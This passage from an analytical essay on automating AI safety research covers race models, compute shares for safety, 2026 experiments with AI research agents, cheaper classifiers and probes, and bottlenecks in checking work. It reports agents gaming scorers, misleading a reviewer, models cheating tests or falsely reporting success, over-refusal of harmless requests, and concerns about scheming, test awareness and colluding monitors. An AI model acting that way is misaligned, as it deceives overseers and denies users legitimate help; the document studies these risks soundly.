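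Finally, safety research may not be able to get far ahead of the systems it is about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they set out this argument for it. Results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, so alignment researchers need capable systems to study. They also need them as research assistants. If both points are right, slowing frontier development also slows safety research, and waiting helps less than the example suggests. How much less depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models.

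### When more capable systems are harder to make safe

In the example, the developer has a fixed amount of safety work to do, but the amount may grow with the system's capability, as it does in the model by Jensen and colleagues. In that model, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise with the safety input to the power α and fall with performance to the power θ, while performance rises with its own input to the power β. Jensen and colleagues use compute as the input but note that their analysis applies to the price of any key input, so cheap AI labour can take the place of cheap compute.

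If a developer uses c times as much input for both purposes, the odds of safety change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

They improve if θ is less than α/β and worsen if it is greater. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold in the equilibrium between identical developers, where cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. They found this by solving the model for many combinations of values and did not give a general proof.

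The dividing line is at θ = 1.75 when α = 0.7 and β = 0.4, and at θ = 0.57 when the two exponents are reversed. Suppose θ is 1, so that a system with ten times the performance is ten times as hard to make safe, and each developer uses ten times as much input for both safety and performance. The odds of safety then double in the first case and halve in the second. A developer's 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would rise to about 95 percent in the first case and fall to about 82 percent in the second.

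A small discount for a single developer can reduce safety for the reason just given. If the discount is large enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap resources for safety. This result requires a prize of fixed size, because a developer that valued higher performance for its own sake would keep spending on it even without serious rivals. AI labour that every developer can use would not give one of them such an advantage.

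Jensen and colleagues also let developers disagree about how productive safety work is. A developer that believes safety work is very productive thinks it needs to invest less to prevent a disaster. This belief is particularly dangerous with automated research, because a developer that overestimated what its AI researchers had achieved would cut its safety effort too far.

### How developers divide the labour

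AI labour extends the safety range only if developers assign it to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about AI development. They argue that racing gives up some safety for speed and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. A developer racing in this sense would tend to put each additional automated researcher on capability work.

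Such a shift could undo even the favourable case. Suppose a developer devoted 20 percent of its research labour to safety before its total labour grew tenfold. If it then cut the safety share to 5 percent, safety research would speed up only 1.9 times, while capability research would speed up 2.7 times. The developer's frontier would be gaining on its safety range, even though it could truthfully say that it had more than doubled its safety labour. The two speed-ups would be equal at a safety share of about 8 percent.

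Past commitments to prevent this have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had not kept the promise. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below both figures, though it covers only compute and is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

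Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how laboratories allocate compute. Anthropic has also discussed reserving resources for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Such a limit would directly address the diversion of AI labour to capability research, provided that it restricted only that research and left safety research free to grow.

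Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their workloads and publish the totals. In their invented examples, capability research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. They argue that companies under pressure could evade the basic version, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to tell the two examples apart, but probably not to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

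Auditors would also need to know whether safety work advances capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares fixed rules that a regulator must choose before it knows how safety research works. When safety work has no effect on capability, and under the cost limits used in the main comparisons, not knowing how productive that work is adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk. When safety work may also advance capability, the regulator's ignorance can add up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of takeoff.

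### Taking the compute from customers

A lab can give safety research more compute without slowing capability research if it takes that compute from serving customers. In Gan's model, a regulator sets one lab's compute shares and limits how much service customers may lose. In the main comparisons, they may lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share of the lab's compute, so every capability arrives on its original date.

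| Rule | Compute for safety | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% |

All three rules below full speed reduce service to customers by the same amount. The last two do better because the lab devotes more to safety early. Safety knowledge gained early reduces nearly all the later danger, and customers lose little service at first because the lab still has few chips and weaker models. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14 percent.

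Rapid progress in automated safety research could reverse this timing, making it better to save some safety compute until the AI researchers have improved. In the model, this requires the productivity of safety research to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month, a rate that doubles productivity in just over a year. The required growth is higher when danger is accumulating quickly. It isn't safe to assume that safety research as a whole will improve that fast. A lab that expected it to would have a legitimate reason to postpone safety work, but could also use that expectation as an excuse.

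Compute for extra safety research should sometimes come from capability research rather than from serving customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays the services of the finished system. In the baseline, the compute should come from serving customers if at least 63.5 percent of all compute can be used to serve them once takeoff ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute. It should also contribute if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes from those figures that safety compute should come from capability research. The answer is sensitive to how much customers value additional service, and the 73 percent includes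 spending on free users.

The model gives the regulated lab no interests of its own and represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on any delay. A real company would lose revenue that it uses to buy chips, and might lose customers to a competitor. It would also be tempted to use the compute taken from customers for capability research, as Gan's racing labs did when they had to spend more on safety.

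Still, a lab in a race can accept this kind of tax more easily than a delay. If it takes the compute for safety from serving customers, it finishes on the same day as an equally able rival that skips safety and keeps serving them. Cheaper AI labour can then make care more attractive, because it reduces how much service the lab has to withhold. The rival could still get ahead by withholding the same service and spending the compute on capability research. By the model's formulas, it would finish about a month earlier if it moved the 9.8 percentage points of compute that the constant rule gives to safety to capability research.

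## What automated safety researchers have achieved and at what price

Several experiments from 2026 measured the discount on safety research, whose size the race models leave open. One is the study Anthropic announced in August 2026, the source of the hourly prices of $4 and $150 that Chen and colleagues compare. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later changed its title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "reliably". The new title is more accurate because the AI researchers worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

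### Training ten failures out of small models

The ten failures include deception (stating something the model otherwise treats as false), sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five could see it and reuse the code. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training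 on test questions, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

To reduce deception, the best method was to ask the small model factual questions in neutral terms, then train it to give the same answers under pressure. Some training prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything.

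Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each failure. A method's result on each benchmark is the percentage by which it closes the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 40, 40 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 20 percent, while the ordinary average is 28. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

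Using several benchmarks mattered. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark as its target for work on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or other data. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second. On a third, the training did harm, widening the gap by 12 percent.

### Tests beyond the agents' own scores

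An improvement on the target benchmarks might reflect quirks of those tests, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the results on the hidden benchmarks to choose one leading method per failure for two further tests.

The first test was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every type of failure and length of conversation, but the gains varied a lot. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. In the second test, Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

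They also checked whether safety training had damaged general abilities, using tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The check rejects a method only if the trained model's margin of error lies entirely below the untrained model's, which in practice requires a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be due to chance, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, because several runs used the same small model. Even so, these methods probably reduce performance by amounts too small for the check to detect.

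### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Reducing one kind of misbehaviour can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran two searches, each a week long, in which they scored ten kinds together. Twelve agents worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger.

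The main obstacle was over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the best acceptable model scored 22 on the combined safety measure, while one that refused too much scored 48. Of the 73 models that failed the checks, 69 failed the one for over-refusal. The agents could have reported much higher safety scores if customers had been willing to accept a less helpful product.

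In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples.

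This is the study's most relevant result for a company in a race, because it concerns a frontier model and took less than three days. But the agents were optimising for this specific audit, while Anthropic's full training presumably has to meet many other goals. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### How the agents compared with people

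Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas in total. The study team then implemented each idea and tested it the same way as the agents' methods.

For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, however, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Without those three, the average is 8.6 hours.

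The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the people could not see how their idea performed and improve it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance. This bias may matter little for the audits, since in the deception audit a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well as the winner.

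The human researchers and the agents sometimes had similar ideas. For example, the best human idea for deception also trained the model towards its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new agent runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that had none. The two groups performed about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to choose the direction on these problems.

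People had already defined the failures and built the benchmarks, though, which was an important part of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, likewise expects AI to take over running well-specified experiments long before it can judge which questions matter.

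### Cheating by the agents

After the runs, a monitoring model looked for cheating in the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one case, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

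The low rate of cheating is encouraging but hard to interpret. The monitor could count only the cheating it detected, and *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current research agents are not good enough at finding such cheating. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A company that relied on such agents would need to keep checking them, and the cost of $4 an hour does not include the staff time for those checks.

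### An earlier experiment with one clear score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had reported a similar experiment in April 2026. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by how much a method closed the gap between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

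Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing.

The agents' methods were less impressive elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, developed on chat data, recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics but 47 percent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. A high score on small models may therefore give a company nothing it can use right away. However, they tested only one idea in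 a simple way, so such methods might still work in production.

These agents cheated too, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Anthropic adds that the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

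### Money and time

The table lists the cost and duration of the two experiments separately. Human labour costs are based on an assumed rate of $150 an hour and, for the two researchers in the second experiment, an assumed eight-hour day.

| Work | Elapsed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One human idea for reducing a failure | Up to 8 hours | Up to $1,200 in labour |
| Five agents, until they beat the best human idea | 6.4 hours on average | About $130 without chips |
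| Five agents, full run | Up to 48 hours | Up to $960 without chips |
| Two researchers tuning known methods | 7 days | About $16,800 in labour |
| Nine agents on the same problem | 5 days | About $18,000 with chips |

An agent's hour costs about 1/38 as much as a person's, but matching the best human idea took five agents working together, so the saving per result is closer to ninefold. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the agents cost about as much as the two researchers would have, but they produced a much better result, which the researchers might not have reached at any price.

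The cost of chips also limits the saving. Twelve agents working for a week at $4 an hour cost about $8,100, but in the week-long searches each agent had eight chips, or about 16,000 chip-hours in total. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $32,000. Using agents instead of humans for the same number of hours would then cut the total bill about eightfold, from roughly $335,000 to $40,000. Making the agents free would cut the remaining bill by only a fifth.

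Elapsed time fell much less than the hourly price. The agents took 6.4 hours to surpass ideas that people had spent up to eight hours on, and five days to do a project that people had spent seven days on. This comparison understates the time saved, because the people in the first experiment had only written proposals and those in the second had got a far worse result. We don't know how long people would have needed to match the agents.

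Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But in their own experiments, the nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress when they were not given different starting directions. Experiments also take time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 150 half-hour training runs, five at a time, take 15 hours however fast the agents think. More chips would shorten this, unless the agents need each result before choosing the next experiment.

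### Safeguards that became cheaper to run

The performance tax has fallen sharply for one important safeguard, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The version from January 2026 adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in it, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, down from 0.019 for the first version.

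Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute needed to screen conversations in two steps. They started with a classifier that read questions and answers together, which was harder to fool than the first version but used 50 percent more compute. They then had a small model screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total, to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. They cut it a further eightfold with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the calculations the main model has already made while answering.

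This case shows that a performance tax can fall more than twentyfold in about a year while protection improves. The reduction came from better design and better models, so it isn't evidence for the value of automated researchers.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for better probe designs. It found one that outperformed the existing designs they tested at practically the same running cost. Using such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model. However, the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

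*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on AI labour. An automated attacker generated many of the conversations used to train the paper's probe, and language models supplied all the labels. In a test, the probe caught 93 percent of harmful passages, compared with 73 percent for a language model that read the text. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the main model's output by only 0.6 percent, although it needed an extra chip. Both monitors could flag up to 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless conversations, so false alarms might still burden legitimate security researchers.

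### Abilities lost in safety training

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on how models lose ability during safety training back to 2021. In 2025, other researchers found the same loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the loss by changing how the model learns. Training moves a model's parameters in the direction that improves its score. When the direction that improves safety would worsen reasoning, the method removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The third column covers five other safety methods.

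| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | Other methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 to 46.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 60.0 to 63.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 64.4 to 72.6 | 73.8 |

The tax has nearly disappeared on these tests. Sun and colleagues report that a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, saw its score on a knowledge test fall from 86.6 to 85.3.

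However, part of the tax now takes the form of refusing harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 percent of harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones, before safety training and 48 percent after it. The rate after training was 22 percent when Sun and colleagues added training against over-refusal. The version in the table appears to be the one that refused 48 percent, since its safety scores are the same. A developer that looked only at reasoning tests would conclude that safety training had almost no downside, while its customers would find that the model refused many legitimate requests.

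### Which costs have fallen

The cost of research labour has clearly fallen, at least for problems that a computer can score. Research on those problems also takes less time, though how much less is unknown. Some safeguards and training methods now reduce model performance less than before, but efforts to raise safety scores repeatedly make models refuse harmless requests. Automated researchers contributed little to most of the savings on running costs.

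In terms of the repeated race, the 2026 experiments are good evidence that the cost of safety, c, is falling and much weaker evidence about the speed edge, s. They timed individual research projects, but none measured the time-to-deployment tax, which the speed edge depends on.

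## Safety work that stays slow when labour is cheap

In 2026, automated researchers finished single projects within days. Before releasing a new system, a developer also has to wait for experiments, learn how the system behaves, check the research and decide what to do. Some of these steps may take just as long when labour is cheap.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a safety programme contains F months of work that extra labour cannot compress and W months that it can. With k times as much labour, the programme takes

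F + W/k

months. In the table, F is 3 and W is 9. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real programme.

| Labour k | Fixed part | Compressible part | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.09 | 3.1 |

The first tenfold increase in labour saves 8.1 months, and the second saves only 0.8 more. Even unlimited labour could not make the programme more than four times as fast, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Once k is 10, doubling the labour saves about two weeks, while cutting F by a month saves the full month.

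The fixed part also limits how far the speed advantage of skipping the programme can fall. If the programme follows 24 months of development, a developer that skips it is 1.5 times as fast when k is 1 and 1.16 times as fast when k is 10. However large k becomes, that developer is never less than 1.125 times as fast. In Han and colleagues' near race, the adoption threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.71 as k rose from 1 to 10, and further increases would barely change it.

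Cheap labour can put safety further behind capabilities. Suppose a capability project also takes 12 months, but extra labour can shorten all but one of them. Ten times as much labour cuts the project to 2.1 months. The safety programme used to take as long as the capability project but now takes nearly twice as long.

### Ideas that depend on earlier ideas

Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order. Suppose a method for aligning advanced AI needs four insights, each building on the last and each taking a researcher three months. Twelve researchers can't find all four in one month, because nobody can start on the second before somebody has found the first. Some alignment researchers think the field's most important work is like this, especially the search for the right concepts for reasoning about minds and goals. They also find that talented newcomers tend to start new lines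 of research instead of speeding up existing ones.

AI can enlarge the staff, and it can also think faster than people. A single AI researcher working ten times as fast as a person would get through the four insights in about five weeks.

The formula does not show this difference because k counts only labour. Suppose that two of the three fixed months are serial thinking and the third is waiting for experiments. A hundred AI researchers working at human speed would need 3.1 months. If each also thought ten times as fast, they would need about 1.2 months: one month of waiting, six days of serial thinking and a few hours for everything else. Serial work that would take people years could therefore take faster-thinking AI much less time.

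This reply assumes that AI can have the necessary ideas. In March 2026, Africa argued that the hard part is turning a vague concern about alignment into a precise question. Africa thought AI was unlikely in the next 18 months to replace human judgement about whether the precise question captures the original concern.

AI has advanced since then. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI has solved several open problems in mathematics, where a proof can be a long chain of dependent steps. But mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, whereas no such rules determine whether a theorem about AI captures what people are worried about.

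Copies of one model may also get stuck on the same bad framework, much as Wen and colleagues' agents settled on similar ideas. A scientific field sometimes abandons a bad framework only when researchers who weren't trained in it arrive. Copies of a model share parameters and training data, so using more compute to run more copies does not make them more varied. Starting early helps more than adding compute, because people can complete part of the chain of work before the systems that need the result exist.

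### Training runs and experiments

Even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for a model to finish training. More compute can shorten this part of F, either by speeding up a run or by allowing several at once. More compute helps less when researchers need the result of one run to choose the next.

Slow experiments limit safety research less than they limit most sciences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that alignment researchers can test hypotheses at the speed of computers, without waiting for the slower physical processes that biologists depend on.

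Alignment research's other advantage is that it needs less compute. It could lose this advantage if pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces models that scheme, which means they covertly pursue their own objective. Researchers might then have to repeat pre-training in many different ways to find one that avoids the problem.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could speed up research in neighbouring fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise at most 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical.

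If elapsed time fell by the same factor as output rose, a sixteenfold limit would put F at about three weeks in a twelve-month programme, far less than the table's three months. But Anthropic's economists present these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the higher one assumes AI can do the checking too.

### Watching how a system behaves over time

A developer may want to know how a system behaves after weeks of continuous use, or after it has learned something new. How much the developer can shorten such a test depends on the kind of failure. If a failure happens at random about once in 1,000 days of use, running 1,000 copies for one day gives a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears only after a system has 90 days of experience, every copy needs those 90 days. Simulation could shorten them, since simulated customers can answer at once while real ones take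 longer, but it may leave out whatever triggers the failure.

Tests also depend on one another. Hobbhahn warns in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. Researchers therefore need ways to measure or reduce this awareness before they can trust their other tests. Similarly, a developer that wants one AI to monitor another first needs evidence that the two will not collude. Faster thinking can shorten each step, but researchers still have to take the steps in this order.

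Much of the preparation for testing a model can be done in parallel. Hobbhahn imagines AI agents building and improving test scenarios around the clock until a developer has perhaps a million complex ones. If the scenarios are ready before the next model arrives, only running the tests has to wait for it.

### What reviewers have to judge

Checking is probably the hardest part of F to shorten, because reviewers often disagree about what good work looks like. This matters for automation, Carlsmith explains, because people who can judge research reliably can train AI on their judgements, or at least see what went wrong and try again. Otherwise, AI may produce work that appeals to its reviewers' biases, exploits flaws in the measure of success, or is too hard for anyone to assess.

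Carlsmith sorts research by the methods people have for judging it. The examples in the last column come from safety research.

| Research | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By whether a score improves | Making a model give in less often to a mistaken user |
| "Normal science" | By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training removes cheating or only hides it |
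| "Conceptual research" | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe |

The experiments in the previous section mostly asked agents to improve a score. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about normal science, because people have a good record of settling questions in physics and biology. He worries most about conceptual research, because experts keep disagreeing about philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. He expects building superintelligence safely to require some conceptual research, though perhaps not much before AI can do alignment research as well as the best people.

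### The same difficulty in other sciences

Evaluation problems also slow capability research, where an AI can cheat on its tests. A company that wants AI to find new medicines likewise has to tell good ideas from bad ones. Companies have strong financial reasons to solve these problems, and Carlsmith thinks that if they succeed in physics or biology, their methods would plausibly work for alignment research too.

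But the methods might come too late. A company could automate capability research first and turn to biology only once it had much more powerful systems, which would be more likely to scheme. Errors in safety research may also do more harm than errors in capability research, because a developer can try again after a failed training run but might not get the chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe.

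*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment research is also harder to score than capability research. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm, but they cannot safely release it to find out. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system.

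In physics, repeated experiments eventually correct bad judgements. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Alignment researchers can't rely on such a process, because a developer that wrongly trusts a system may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

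### Errors that people are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if the AIs doing it are not scheming. When developers train an AI on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook.

AI can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later, AI systems doing research might rely on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

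Some current models already give unreliable reports when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases. They grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect reviewers to find AI errors harder to spot than human ones, but they infer this from how developers train models rather than from a direct comparison.

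Research is harder to check when AI can write many more papers than people can. There are more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more of them. Mistakes also spread once AI designs the measures of success, because a flaw in a measure affects every later project that tries to improve the score.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

People can combine sound studies and still reach a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

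As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to be scheming. A safe model passes every study, while a scheming one passes each with a probability of one third. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that the model is scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model passes every study. The risk that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 11 after ten passes, and still about 1 in 11 after a hundred. A developer could use a lot of cheap labour on more such studies and learn almost nothing. It would do better to test the theory itself or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

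Reviewers can easily see that two papers use the same technique, but they may miss similarities that arise because the same model wrote both, or biases in the papers that the reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. Choosing a few key papers reduces the number of connections to examine, but if AI chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

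### How long the checking takes

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. Hall reports that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter.

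In the example programme, a tenfold increase in labour cuts W from 9 months to 0.9, saving 8.1 months. If people spend a quarter of that saving on checking, the checking takes about two months, more than twice as long as the AI took to do the work. The programme then takes 5.9 months instead of 3.9. With a hundredfold increase in labour and the same share of the saving spent on checking, it still takes 5.3 months.

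This conversion is rough because the survey measured scientists' working hours rather than delays to their projects. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

A biologist may have to test a predicted protein function in a living system, while a computer scientist can test code on the spot. In an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle without a laboratory. That should help much of alignment research. But Codreanu still expects validation to need people in the short and medium term, even if models become very good.

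Records of how scientists use AI also show that they stay involved. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its work. Within a given kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more expertise. This average covers all kinds of scientific work, including reading and writing, so it may understate the effort that an important safety judgement needs.

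### How far AI can do the checking

AI can review research as well as produce it. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise other AI. Carlsmith describes several ways to do this: AI can split a difficult judgement into easier ones, argue both sides of a question in front of a human judge, or work as a large team of agents on a single important decision. Faster thinking and more compute would both make such reviews quicker.

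Reviewers can also examine how the AI produced the research. If they have good evidence that it was trying to do honest work, they need to guard less against deliberate deception. This evidence might come from the AI's behaviour on tasks they can judge, or from its internal computations. A scheming model could try to distort the evidence, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent scheming.

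Researchers can test oversight methods on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce those results with its help. Researchers could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps readers find them. AI could design and run many such experiments, so automating the research that people can check would help them check the rest.

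Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are enough. When AI splits up a judgement, experts may still disagree about the parts, such as how far results from a weak model apply to a strong one. Debate and similar methods also depend on people being able to recombine the parts easily, which is difficult when the parts share hidden assumptions.

One of their proposals would reduce the amount of reading. AI would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a separate AI would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone. The better its predictions, the more confident people could be that the new studies had kept the important information.

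Research doesn't have to pause for checking. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI keeps working while people review its output and intervene only if they find a problem. Then only the review left when the research ends adds to F. The developer still has to wait for that review before releasing a system, because correcting a problem after release might not undo the harm.

How much delay remains should therefore depend on the research question. When a program can score the result, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people mainly need to design good tests and look for cheating. When the question is whether a new kind of system is safe, speed is less useful, because working faster does not fix a reviewer's poor method of judgement. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, yet regards extra time as extremely valuable.

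### Decisions that organisations have to make

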